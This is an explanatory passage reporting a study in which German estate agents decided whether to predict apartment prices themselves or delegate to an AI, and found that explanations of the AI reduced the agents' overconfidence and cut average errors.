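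*Knowing (Not) to Know* found that explanations can also correct people's trust in themselves. The researchers asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments each. For each apartment, the agents could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, without seeing its answer. Half had first seen graphs of how features such as floor area affected the AI's predictions in general. These results are for the apartments whose details the agents saw before deciding:

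| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of own predictions within 10% of the price | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual share | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Expected share for the AI | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanation made the agents less overconfident, but it didn't significantly change their beliefs about the AI's accuracy or their own skill at predicting prices. A questionnaire about trust in the AI might have found little effect, even though the average error fell by 45%.

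Delegating more often explains only part of the improvement. If the agents had delegated 54% of the apartments but their average errors on kept and delegated apartments had stayed the same, the overall error would have fallen to only about €290,000. The rest probably came from choosing better which apartments to keep. The researchers support this with a further test. When agents had to decide whether to delegate before seeing any details of the apartment, the explanation made no difference to the accuracy of their predictions for the apartments they kept.

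The agents would have done even better by delegating every apartment to the AI, whose average error was €113,524. Even those who had seen the explanation delegated only slightly more than half the apartments, and they still expected to be right about three times as often as they were.
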